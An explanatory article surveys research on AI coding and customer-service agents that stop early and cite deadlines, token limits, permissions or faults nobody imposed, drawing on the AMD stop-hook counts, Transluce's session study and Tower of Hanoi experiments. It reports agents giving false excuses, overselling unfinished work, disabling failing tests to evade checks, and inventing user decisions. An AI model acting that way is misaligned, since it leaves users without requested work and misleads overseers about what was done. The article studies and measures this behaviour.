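# Invented constraints: AI agents that cite deadlines, limits and obstacles nobody imposed

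## What counts as an invented constraint

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell or a browser. Agents sometimes stop before finishing a task and blame a deadline, budget, missing permission or other obstacle that does not exist. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix fifteen bugs and sets no deadline. The agent fixes four and reports that the other eleven must wait "given time constraints".

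In this example, the model runs inside a harness, software that gives it tools, passes it messages and decides when the run ends. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Bug fixing steadily fills the window, because every file the agent opens and every test log it reads goes in. Some harnesses use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary so that the agent can carry on within the same window.

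Leaving eleven bugs alone is a shortcut, which here means omitting, faking or weakening part of a task that the user asked for in full. The agent's stated reason, the phrase about time, is an invented constraint because the agent asserts a limit that nobody imposed and nothing in its environment shows. The term applies whether or not the agent believes the claim. Agents give such reasons in their reports to users and in their written reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers or acts (often called its chain of thought).

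### Kinds of claim

Deadlines are only one version. The documented claims fall into about six kinds:

- Time: in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt mentions agents that pleaded time constraints where none existed.
- Tokens or money: "writing down the whole solution will make me run out of output tokens" is a sample phrase from the detector that Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, built to find such claims.
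- Missing permission: Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, report a banking agent that cited "audit restrictions", though its instructions mentioned no audit.
- Technical fault: the same banking agent blamed a slow hand-off to a "billing module", when its instructions described a single screen with a loading symbol and no such module.
- Infeasibility: an agent declares a result impossible, or reports a fundamental blocker, when the result is hard but probably within reach. Redwood Research describes this as common.
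- Scope: an agent sorted open work into a group labelled "Acceptable to defer to v1.5.7". The developer, who tells the story in O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why*, had planned no such version and had told the agent to put every fix into the current one.

Some claimed constraints are much easier to check than others. The user knows whether there was a deadline, and counting tokens settles most claims about running out of context. Refuting a claim that a task is infeasible may require someone to do the task, and Redwood Research acknowledges that the obstacle is sometimes real. Claims about tokens are informally called "context anxiety", a term from the software company Cognition. Igbinedion and colleagues use it for cases where a model expresses worry about its token limit despite having enough tokens to finish.

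### Three questions

Three questions help classify an agent's claim about a limit: did anyone impose the limit, does anything the agent could see suggest it, and would it have prevented the work?

"Anyone" covers the user, the company that runs the agent and the harness. Nobody imposes a software fault or a mathematical impossibility, so for those the first question is whether the obstacle exists. A person judging the claim has to read everything the agent could see, including its instructions, the files it opened and the output of its tools, because even a stray word can matter. Redwood Research tentatively advises against any wording that implies hurry, because an agent will sometimes use it as an excuse to stop.

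The answers separate four cases, shown here with variations on the fifteen bugs.

| Case | Did anyone impose it? | Could the agent see a sign of it? | Would it have prevented the work? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | The user says to stop at noon, and noon comes after the fourth fix |
| Limit reasonably inferred | No | Yes | It would have, had it been real | A calendar file lists a release that evening; the team has cancelled it but left the file alone |
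| Real limit wrongly measured | Yes | Yes | No | The user allows three hours; the whole job needs two, and the agent estimates six |
| Invented constraint | No | No | No | No deadline appears anywhere |

An agent could also cite a limit that happens to exist but that it had no way of knowing about, in which case its claim would be true but unsupported.

Wrong measurement is a realistic case. In the experiments reported in *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, agents consistently overestimated how long tasks would take. On one set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable overestimated threefold and OpenAI's Sol sevenfold, and the error was worst on short tasks. An agent with a one-hour limit and a task that takes thirty minutes would expect to need ninety minutes if it overestimated threefold. If it then cut the task down to fit, it would be citing a real limit that the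 full task would not have exceeded.

The questions apply to the limit the agent names, which may not be the one that holds it back. In the tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, a rule barred the banking agent from opening the customer's billing data, so it could not have given the customer the figures. The agent instead cited a nonexistent hand-off between computer systems, so its claim counts as invented even though the agent was blocked.

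One statement can also combine a fair inference with invented details. In some of the later sessions, the experimenters put fragments of an error message in the agent's instructions, including a cut-off "ERROR 502: Gateway Ti...". The agent filled in the rest, adding a thirty-second timeout and a retry mechanism. A gateway error is a fair inference from that fragment, but nothing in it supports the thirty seconds or the retries.

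### The context window as an example

A wrong measurement is hard to tell from an invention when the constraint is a token limit. Suppose the coding agent has a context window of 200,000 tokens. It stops after 120,000, with four bugs fixed, and writes that it has run out of room. If each fix took 30,000 tokens, the remaining 80,000 would be enough for two more.

In a harness without compaction, the context window is a real limit, but the agent has misjudged how much work it allows. Fifteen fixes at 30,000 tokens each would need 450,000, so the agent would be right to say that it cannot finish the list in one session. But it can still attempt a fifth bug. It needs to reserve some tokens for saving its work and writing the report, but nowhere near the remaining 80,000.

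With compaction, the window no longer prevents the work, because the harness will summarize the session and let the agent continue. How to classify the claim then depends on what the agent could see. If its instructions don't mention compaction, the agent has inferred an end to the session from a window that does exist, which is not unreasonable. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, recommends telling the model about compaction because Claude may otherwise start to wrap up as it approaches the limit. If the instructions say that the session will continue, an agent that says the session is ending has invented a constraint and contradicted its instructions.

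A harness can make it harder to tell whether a constraint is invented by showing the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that model occasionally trims its own work or suggests a new session in very long sessions, most often when it can see such a countdown. The count may be accurate, but the agent is wrong about what will happen when it reaches zero.

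The agent could have said, more defensibly, that it stopped because its work was becoming less reliable. Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent, Claude Code, warns that performance degrades as the context window fills, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* notes that summaries made during compaction can drop decisions or exact details. But that reason concerns the quality of the work, and the user might well prefer eleven imperfect fixes to none.

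The same arithmetic applies to published experiments. Igbinedion and colleagues gave models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. They report that a Claude model needs about 25 tokens to write out a move and had an allowance of 64,000. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 26,000 tokens, so a model that says "I cannot print all the moves" is mistaken. Twelve disks take 4,095 moves, or about 102,000 tokens, so the same statement is correct, although the paper describes even its hardest puzzles as within the models' limits.

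### Error, confabulation and lie

A false claim is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and makes it to mislead. If the speaker believes the claim, it is an error. Confabulation is giving a plausible explanation without access to the real cause and without intent to deceive.

The agent with the fifteen bugs could be doing any of these, and the user would read the same three words in each case. Perhaps it overestimated the work and concluded that the session would end first, which would be an error. Perhaps its training inclined it to stop, and it then produced the sort of phrase people put in such reports, which would be confabulation. Or it may have registered that there was no deadline and cited one anyway so that the user would accept the result.

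Redwood Research finds it hard to tell whether agents believe their excuses, and their behaviour gives only weak clues. When asked directly whether it has carried out the full instructions, an agent typically admits at once that it has not, which suggests that this information was available to it all along. But an agent could know that a task is unfinished without knowing that the deadline it cited is fictitious.

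A confession does not settle the matter either. According to the O'Reilly article, a model has no access to its own weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and when a user asks why it did something, it writes a believable story that fits the outcome. When the developer in the article asked what the agent meant by carrying work forward, it answered, "I was inventing a phantom future release to defer work into." This apparent admission of lying may be such a story.

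Rodríguez and colleagues come closer to alleging intent. They contrast the banking agent's inventions with ordinary hallucination, in which a model states something false because it does not know the truth. The agent's falsehoods all blamed an outside system for the agent's failure to help, a pattern the researchers call strategic. That seems a fair description of the statements' effect, but an excuse can help a speaker who never planned it, and the researchers concede that strategic and coincidental fabrication are hard to tell apart without evidence from inside the model.

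### Three separate faults

Taking a shortcut, giving a false reason for it and failing to disclose it are different faults, and an agent can commit one without the others. The agent in the opening example disclosed its shortcut, so its user knows that eleven bugs remain.

Redwood Research counts skipping work without a good reason as misbehaviour even when the agent reports it, though it considers reporting the omission substantially better than hiding it. Anthropic similarly suggests instructing Claude Fable 5.1 that if one part of a task is blocked, it should complete every other part and say exactly what it left out and why, because scaling the task down is the user's decision.

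An agent can also make the false claim without taking a shortcut. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, some models cited concerns about their token limits but still solved the puzzle.

Agents probably skip work silently more often than they invent a constraint to excuse it. Redwood Research reports that agents typically dropped parts of a task without stating any reason, so a count of invented constraints will miss many shortcuts. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic treats silent omission as a fault in its own right. It asks Claude to help as well as it can or else make clear where it is falling short, in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*.

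A reader who accepts the false claim stops checking. If an agent leaves eleven bugs untouched without explanation, the user will ask what happened, but a user who is told that time ran out may simply schedule another session. Redwood Research found that excuses of this kind often satisfied the AI reviewers it had set up to catch unfinished work. Agents also tended to skip the harder parts, so a reader who stops checking is likely to miss the work that most needed attention.

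Researchers offer three main explanations for this behavior. Igbinedion and colleagues argue that the agent misjudges what the task needs and gives up because it expects to run out of tokens. Redwood Research suspects that training has rewarded stopping early, for instance through a length penalty (a lower reward for using more tokens, time or money), and that the agent makes up a reason for stopping. Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the excuse to conflicting rules and pressure from the user, which can leave an agent with no honest reply that satisfies every instruction.

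## How often agents make such claims

There is no good general estimate of how often agents invent constraints. The closest are two counts from everyday coding, a tally of suspicious phrases by a team at the chipmaker AMD and a study of 8,600 sessions by the research group Transluce, but neither measures invented constraints directly. Experiments come closer to measuring them, but under deliberately difficult conditions. For example, Rodríguez and colleagues found fabricated faults in six of eight sessions with their banking agent, and Igbinedion and colleagues counted how many failed puzzles involved a claim of insufficient tokens.

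### The AMD count

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at AMD, filed a public bug report about Claude Code on GitHub. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she and her collaborator Ben Vanik had been running more than fifty agent sessions at once on work such as graphics drivers. Vanik posted a copy of the report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), with the script that produced its phrase counts. The data cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command) from January 30 to April 1.

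The script is a stop hook, which the harness runs whenever the agent finishes responding. It searches the agent's last message for 49 phrases in a fixed order. At the first match, it makes the agent keep working and sends it a correction, such as "Sessions are unlimited. Continue working." The next time the agent finishes, the script lets it stop regardless of what it wrote, because the two could otherwise loop forever. The script can therefore match only once per turn, meaning the work that follows a user's message. It also misses turns that the user interrupts, because stop hooks don't run then, according to Anthropic's documentation.

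The AMD report gives a total of 173 matches in 17 days from March 8, sorted into five categories.

| Category | Matches | Example | Does the phrase assert a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership dodging | 73 | "not caused by my changes" | Sometimes, by implying that a fault lies outside the task |
| Permission-seeking | 40 | "should I continue?" | No |
| Premature stopping | 18 | "good stopping point" | No |
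| Known-limitation labeling | 14 | "known limitation" | Sometimes, by implying that a fault has to stay |
| Session-length excuses | 4 | "continue in a new session" | Yes |
| No category given | 24 | | Unknown |

The last row is the gap between the stated total and the five categories, which add up to only 149. benvanik's copy has the same figures, so later writers did not introduce the mistake by copying. That copy also contains a daily log that adds up to 176, although its heading restricts it to some of the team's projects. The published script keeps no tally, so the counting must have happened separately. Claude wrote the report from the session files, and the report does not explain the difference. The team may have run several versions of the script, since the report lists "natural checkpoint" among the phrases caught, but the published version would not match it.

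The script classed only four matches as session-length excuses, about 2% of the stated total. If all 24 uncategorized matches belonged there too, the share would be 16%. But the script was poor at finding such excuses. Its phrases don't cover time, tokens, context or budgets, so it would miss "given time constraints". It also looks for ownership phrases first and stops at the first match, so if an agent blamed both an old bug and the length of the session, the script would record only the old bug. It classes "next session" as permission-seeking. The script could also overcount, since "getting long" would match a remark about a long file, so some of the four may not be excuses.

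Calculating a rate also requires the number of times the agent finished responding during those 17 days, which the AMD report does not give. User prompts are a reasonable substitute because each one starts a turn. They are a better one than the 6,852 session files, which go back to January. Dividing the matches by the 3,975 prompts the team analyzed from March 8 to April 1 gives about 4 matches per 100 prompts. The rate per finished response was probably somewhat higher, because the prompts cover an extra week and the user cut some turns short.

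Laurenzo's team reported no matches before March 8 and took the later rise as evidence that the agent had got worse. However, they added each phrase in response to a specific incident, so the script may not have existed before the trouble began. Unless someone also ran it on the older messages, the zero is little evidence of a change. Other measures in the report do not depend on the script, and they point to a real decline. The agent read 6.6 files per edit in early February and 2.0 by mid-March.

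### Anthropic's response

Laurenzo blamed a cut in the model's written reasoning. Her team estimated that its median length had fallen from about 2,200 characters to about 600, and noted that Anthropic had begun hiding it from users in early March.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on April 6 that hiding the reasoning affected only the interface, VibeCodeHQ reports. He attributed the shorter reasoning to two product changes, both of which users could reverse. Since February 9 the model had adjusted the length of its own reasoning, and since March 3 the default effort setting had been medium instead of high. Laurenzo said her team had already tried different effort settings and none had changed the behavior the hook was catching. In a separate discussion, Cherny acknowledged that the model had sometimes responded without any reasoning, and that fabricated answers had come from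 those turns. His April 6 reply, as VibeCodeHQ describes it, did not address the phrase counts.

By late April, several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026). In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three product changes and said it had resolved all of them by April 20. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the faults were in the harness, not the models. He singled out a bug, introduced on March 26, that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. That bug cannot explain the AMD matches, because the last one in the daily log is from March 25. The timing of the medium effort setting does fit, since it was introduced five days before the first match.

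Whatever the cause, the AMD figures come from an unusual month. Even if every match were an invented constraint, the figures would be a poor guide to how Claude Code behaved before or after that month.

### The Transluce study

Transluce had a model read whole sessions instead of searching for phrases. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), its researchers combined sessions from their own coding work with *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers. They looked for two kinds of behavior:

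- Overselling: the agent leads the user to believe that its work is more complete, or better checked, than the evidence in the session supports.
- Monitor evasion: the agent weakens or bypasses a check on its own work without the user's permission, for instance by switching off a failing test.

Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric. For overselling, it collected the agent's statements about what it had done and what worked, looked for evidence behind each one, and assessed whether a reasonable user would be misled. It recorded whether the behavior was present, whether the verdict was a close call and whether the case was severe. A case could be severe because of its consequences, such as untested code going into live use, or because the conduct was flagrant, such as inventing test results.

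The researchers tuned the rubrics on 100 random sessions and compared the verdicts with a small hand-labeled set. They had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case against every severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. They didn't do this for milder verdicts, so the overall rates are probably less reliable than the rates of severe verdicts.

| Source of sessions | Overselling | Severe overselling | Monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion |
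|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% of 4,788 | 1.8% | 14.7% of 4,990 | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own work | 5.7% of 3,627 | 0.1% | 0.7% of 3,671 | 0.0% |

The paper's conclusion presents the severe rates of 1.8% and 1.9% as if they applied to all 8,600 sessions, but they apply only to SWE-chat. Across both sources, each rate is about 1%. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit code review rules that an agent could break.

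Overselling and monitor evasion both differ from inventing a constraint. An agent that oversells presents unfinished work as finished, whereas an agent that invents a constraint usually admits the work is unfinished but gives a false reason. The overselling rubric excludes gaps the agent discloses, so the agent that left eleven bugs unfixed "given time constraints" would pass if the rest of its report was accurate. The monitor evasion rubric treats reporting an obstacle and stopping as correct behavior. The researchers considered measuring laziness but decided not to, because it was hard to prove that an agent had neglected something it could have done. The 34.7% is therefore neither a rate of false excuses nor an upper limit on that rate.

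In the study, agents that skipped tests frequently said this was safe because the tests covered unrelated files or the failures were already there. The agents seldom checked, and the researchers could not determine whether most of these claims were true. The largest AMD category consists of the same kind of claim. Vanik's script treats all such claims as false because of a project rule that every test passes before the agent starts work. That rule may well have held in his projects, but the script does not check whether it did.

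The other observation is a single session in which an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature. Its question tool was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. The agent invented specific choices and recorded them as the user's decisions in a file that later agents would treat as binding. The user noticed and objected.

### Why no general rate follows

The same judge, using the same rubric, found overselling six times as often in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. The two groups of users differed in their tasks and instructions, and probably in the models they used. Opus 4.6 produced 3,741 of the 4,788 SWE-chat sessions in the overselling count, so the result mostly describes one model from early 2026. Rates for the other models ranged from 17.4% for Opus 4.7 to 62.2% for Haiku 4.5, but those two rates come from only 46 and 37 sessions. The researchers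 warn against comparing models at all, because people gave them different work.

Heavy users are especially unrepresentative. Laurenzo's team let agents work alone for half an hour or more, with over 5,000 words of project rules. Long, difficult tasks give an agent more opportunities to stop early, and a long list of rules gives it more to contradict. People are also more likely to write a script for catching excuses, or an article about them, if they have already had trouble. The developer in the O'Reilly article saw a new attempt to defer work every few days. That is often, but without the total number of tasks it can't be converted into a rate.

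System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, could provide better figures than the counts above, none of which comes from a system card. A developer can give every model the same tasks and knows which limits it has set, so it could report the share of unfinished tasks for which the agent gave a false reason.

Phrase matching both overcounts and undercounts these claims. It catches true statements, since some bugs really are older than the agent's changes, and harmless ones, such as "I also fixed an existing bug." It misses excuses in unfamiliar words. Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion*, an anonymous guide, warns that blocking one phrase makes such misses more likely, because an agent that may not call a bug "pre-existing" will assign it to "a separate refactor" instead. The guide has no measurements, but the claim is plausible because the agent learns from the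 correction which wording to avoid.

### From matched phrases to invented constraints: a hypothetical example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a script like Vanik's checks 5,000 final messages and flags 200 of them, or 4%. Someone then compares each flagged message with the full log of its session and finds that:

- 80 make no claim about a limit;
- 70 cite a real limit;
- 10 cite a limit that the agent reasonably inferred or wrongly measured;
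- 40 cite an invented constraint.

Only one in five flagged messages contains what the script was meant to find. Counting only those messages gives a rate of 40 in 5,000, or 0.8%.

The reader next takes a random sample of 300 from the 4,800 messages that the script did not flag. Six of them, or 2%, contain an invented constraint in words that were not on the list. At that rate, 96 of the 4,800 would contain one, which brings the estimated total to 136 in 5,000, or 2.7%.

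In general, if the script flags *M* of *N* messages,

rate = (*M* × *p* + (*N* − *M*) × *q*) / *N*

where *p* is the share of flagged messages that contain an invented constraint and *q* is the same share among unflagged messages. Here *p* is 20% and *q* is 2%. The AMD report gives neither.

Most of the uncertainty comes from *q*, because it applies to so many messages. Six cases in a sample of 300 give a 95% confidence interval for *q* of about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the overall rate could be as low as 1.5% or as high as 4.9%. If the reader checked 1,200 unflagged messages and again found 2%, the range for the overall rate would narrow to roughly 2.0% to 3.7%.

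The measured rate also depends on the unit counted. The AMD script counts final messages, while Transluce counts whole sessions, which can contain many final messages. If each session in the example had ten final messages, and each message independently had a 2.7% chance of containing an invented constraint, about 24% of sessions would contain at least one.

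## The view that agents misjudge what a task needs

The most charitable explanation of an invented constraint is honest error. The agent overestimates the remaining work, concludes that it will not fit within its limits and sincerely says so. This is plausible because agents have little to base an estimate on. A model has no direct count of the tokens it writes, and it knows its remaining allowance only if someone supplies the figure. The work is also unpredictable. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt each task four times. The run that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. An agent facing that much variation will sometimes guess far too high, even if its guesses are right on average. Stopping early would then be sensible, because an answer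 that hits the token limit is cut off.

Honest error can explain only claims that depend on an estimate, such as running out of tokens or a result being out of reach. It cannot explain the banking agent's claim about a nonexistent billing module, which did not depend on an estimate. It can explain a claim about running out of tokens only if the agent made a high estimate before stopping and would have continued had the estimate been lower.

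### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The idea grew out of an argument about whether reasoning models can really reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that models' accuracy on puzzles collapsed beyond a certain difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were choosing to stop. At about 10 tokens a move, a nine-disk solution takes 511 moves and about 5,100 tokens, while a 64,000-token limit allows up to twelve disks. Since most models failed before nine, Lawsen suggested that they might misjudge how much they could write. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the model abandons the attempt because it predicts that the solution will not fit.

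Lawsen's evidence also fits a different reading. One model stopped "to avoid making this too long", which expresses a preference for brevity and mentions no limit. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always got it right in a small number of trials, so they knew the method. They may have declined to list the moves because they expected to run out of tokens, or because thousands of near-identical lines seemed pointless.

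Length cannot explain every collapse either. *The Illusion of Thinking* also found one on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves.

### The *Lost in Context* experiment

Igbinedion and colleagues tested this suggestion in an experiment they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They gave each of six models 30 Tower of Hanoi puzzles at each of nine sizes, from two disks to twelve (leaving out nine and eleven). Of the 1,620 runs, 1,585 were usable after technical errors. They prompted the models to show their reasoning and then write every move on its own line.

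A judge model checked the reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long, impractical or impossible to write out in full. The researchers called a failed run "anxiety-driven" if it contained such a statement and "capability-driven" if it did not.

As in the earlier example, a Claude model would need about 102,000 tokens to list the 4,095 moves for twelve disks. The other models split text into fewer tokens, about 13 a move, so they would need only about 53,000.

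| Model | Most tokens it could write | Tokens to list 12-disk solution | Share of failures with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64,000 | 102,000 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60,000 | 53,000 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | 53,000 | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 128,000 | 53,000 | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64,000 | 102,000 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | 53,000 | 5.1% |

Models vary widely in how often they make such a claim when they fail, and the variation does not follow the size of the allowance. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 had the same allowance and needed the same number of tokens per move, yet Sonnet 3.7 was about seven times as likely to make the claim. The individual model clearly matters, whether because of how it estimates or how its developer trained it.

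### How many of the claims were false

The judge's instructions do not mention the model's token allowance, so the judge also counted true claims, such as a Claude model's statement that a twelve-disk solution would not fit. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had room for the list of moves, but it would have left fewer than 7,000 tokens for the reasoning the prompt also requested.

The paper's accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Sonnet 3.7 solved none of the twelve-disk puzzles, which make up about 35% of its failures. The researchers report that it refused nearly all of the hardest puzzles. If so, its claim was true in nearly half of the failures where it made one. Twelve-disk puzzles make up about 39% of Sonnet 4.5's failures, so all its claims could have been true.

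These figures are rough, because the accuracy table contains at least one mistake. It lists Sonnet 4.5 as solving 2% of the twelve-disk puzzles, which is less than one puzzle in 30, and the researchers themselves estimated that the solution would not fit.

The judge also made mistakes. The main results rely on a single judge model, and the researchers checked them with a panel of six, whose members agreed with one another on 77.9% of pairwise comparisons. Three people then labeled 50 of the reasoning texts. Measured against their consensus, the panel wrongly flagged 21.2% of the texts without a claim and missed 20.0% of those with one. The people also found the task hard, and their agreement with one another scored 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

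If the judge had wrongly flagged a fifth of every model's claim-free texts, no model could have scored as low as 5.1%. The error rate must therefore vary between models or between the single judge and the panel, and the small differences in the lower half of the table mean little. The figures for Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 are too high to attribute to judge error. Many of the two models' claims must also have been false, because both often failed at seven, eight and ten disks, where the moves would have fit easily.

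### Did the models overestimate?

To test whether miscalibration lies behind the claims, the researchers asked each model for a token estimate and calculated

*T* = estimated tokens required / actual tokens used

A value of 1 is a perfect estimate. The researchers capped the most extreme 1% of values at each end so that a few extreme estimates would not skew the averages. On average, models overestimated by about 24% in runs with a claim and underestimated by about 19% in runs without one. They conclude that overestimation leads models to give up, and describe it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

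This evidence is weaker because the researchers asked for the models' estimates after the run, rather than before the models decided whether to continue. They also describe the estimated quantity in two ways. The formula refers to the tokens *required*, but the accompanying text defines this as the number the model thinks it has *used*. The prompt also mixes the two. It introduces the task as counting the tokens required to output a solution, then shows the model its finished answer and asks how many tokens it contains.

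The difference matters when a model stops partway. Suppose it writes 341 of the 1,023 moves for ten disks and breaks off. At 13 tokens a move, the text it wrote contains 4,433 tokens and the complete solution would contain 13,299. If the model takes the question to be about the complete solution and answers perfectly, *T* is 3, which looks like a threefold overestimate. It would not take many such cases to produce the published result. If one in five runs with a claim had a ratio of 3 and the other four had the same 19% underestimate as the claim-free runs, the average would be

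0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.81 ≈ 1.25

or an overestimate of 25%.

The models may have followed the instruction literally and counted only the text in front of them. Then stopping early would not inflate the ratio in this way, but the ratio would measure how well a model counts tokens in a finished text, not how well it predicts the length of an unwritten answer. Counting errors could also produce the same pattern without affecting the decision to stop. A model that guesses a similar length for every text will overestimate short texts, such as abandoned answers, and underestimate long ones.

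The comparison may also reflect differences in the models and puzzles in each group. Claims were most common with Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, and on the larger puzzles. The researchers adjusted for model and difficulty when they studied accuracy, but they do not describe doing so for the token ratio.

### Accuracy and length

For accuracy, they fitted the regression

accuracy = *α* + *β* × claim + model effect + disk effect + error

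where *claim* is 1 if the judge found one and 0 otherwise. The model and disk effects allow for some models being better than others and some puzzles being harder. The estimate of *β* is −0.153, so a run with a claim was 15.3 percentage points less likely to succeed than a comparable run without one.

The paper's introduction attributes this to misestimating tokens, but the regression does not include the estimates. Part of the result is also true almost by definition, because the prompt requires every move, so a model that announces it will not write them all out, and then doesn't, has failed.

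The adjustment for difficulty is also imperfect, because it assumes that an extra disk lowers every model's accuracy equally. In the accuracy table, going from seven to eight disks lowered accuracy by 22 points for o4 Mini and 33 points for Sonnet 3.7. If models tend to make claims on the puzzles that are hardest for them in particular, the regression will attribute some of the effect of that difficulty to the claims.

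A second regression covers only the 1,007 correct answers. Those with a claim were about 2,300 tokens (54%) longer than those without one. Igbinedion and colleagues interpret the extra length as wasted effort caused by worry, but a model that struggles with a puzzle might well both write more and comment on the length. In their second task, models looked for the shortest path through a grid with obstacles. Answers with a claim were again less accurate, but the correct ones were shorter than correct answers without a claim.

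Failed runs also provide some evidence against the idea that models gave up before making a serious attempt. On the Tower of Hanoi, failures with a claim used more tokens than failures without one. Harder puzzles may explain the difference, but many of these models still did a lot of work before they failed.

### Training the claims away

The researchers also tried to train a model out of the behavior. They collected correct solutions from several models, discarded any whose reasoning contained a claim, and trained the small open model GPT-OSS-20B on the remaining reasoning. They trained a control version on correct solutions without that filter. In the main test of generalization, they trained on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested on puzzles with odd numbers.

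The share of runs with claims fell from 28% to 12% with five disks and from 63% to 34% with seven. Accuracy changed as follows.

| Test | Before training | Trained without claims | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| 5×5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7×7 grid | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
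| 9×9 grid | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The five-disk result is the best evidence that the filter matters. The filtered version solved 25 of 30 puzzles and the control only 14, a gap that is unlikely to be luck. But the untrained model had already solved 23, so filtering mostly prevented the damage from training on unfiltered solutions. The gain of two puzzles over the untrained model could easily be chance.

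The model gained 26.7 points on the smallest grids, although it had seen no grids in training. The control gained 20.0 points without any filtering, and the remaining difference is two grids out of 30. Worry about length is unlikely to have caused the original model's failures on these grids, since a solution takes about ten moves and the prompt asks for one short line per move. Training on correct reasoning probably taught the model something more general about working through a puzzle.

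The training has a drawback as a remedy, because the filtered model persisted for longer without solving many more puzzles, and wrote up to 38,000 tokens on ones it still got wrong. This suggests that the model had learned to keep going, and had not merely stopped using certain phrases. It does not show that the model had become better at estimating. The researchers list token calibration as something they measured after training, but report no results for it. The training might equally have weakened a habit of stopping early that had nothing to do with estimates, such as one learned from a length penalty.

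### Newer models usually underestimate

The six models in the main experiment date from 2025. Later studies cover newer models and generally find the opposite bias. Most of these studies collect estimates before or during the work, which tests the theory better.

Bai and colleagues let coding agents inspect a task and run its existing tests, then asked how many tokens a full solution would take. All eight models tended to guess too low, including Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5. Their estimates correlated only weakly with actual use, at 0.39 or less. A worked example in the prompt might have influenced the guesses, but the underestimates got worse when the researchers removed it for two models.

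These figures are not directly comparable to a context window because they count the session so far again each time the agent sends it back to the model. A long run can therefore use millions of tokens without filling the window, and an agent could underestimate that total while still overestimating how much of the window it needs. But the models also underestimated the tokens they would write, which is closer to what the Tower of Hanoi experiment measured.

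*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents estimate what they still need partway through a task. The researchers recorded agents working without a budget, then replayed each run and asked the same model at every step how much more it would need. The model could also answer that the task was impossible. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four kinds of task. In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates that missed were more often too low than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

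Agents also tend to be too confident that they will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found overconfidence in every model they tested, and in several it grew worse over the course of a long task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes a Gemini agent that estimated a 77% chance that it had succeeded, when its true success rate was 22%. An agent that tends to get discouraged partway through a task should instead underestimate its chance of success.

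Agents often fail to notice when a task is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed tools that a task required and asked nine models to judge whether it could still be done. The models wrongly went ahead in between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% of cases. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested older models such as GPT-4o and found that they recognized fewer than 10% of impossible planning tasks, but wrongly called a task impossible in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones.

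The agents in the experiments described earlier overestimated clock time. But newer agents do not seem to have a general tendency to overestimate tokens or feasibility, so such a tendency cannot explain the limits they invent in those areas.

### Occasional overestimates

A weaker version of the theory could still be true. Invented constraints may be uncommon, in which case occasional overestimates would be enough to explain them, and a model that usually guesses too low can still sometimes guess far too high. The Tower of Hanoi results would fit this version, since models underestimated in the runs without a claim.

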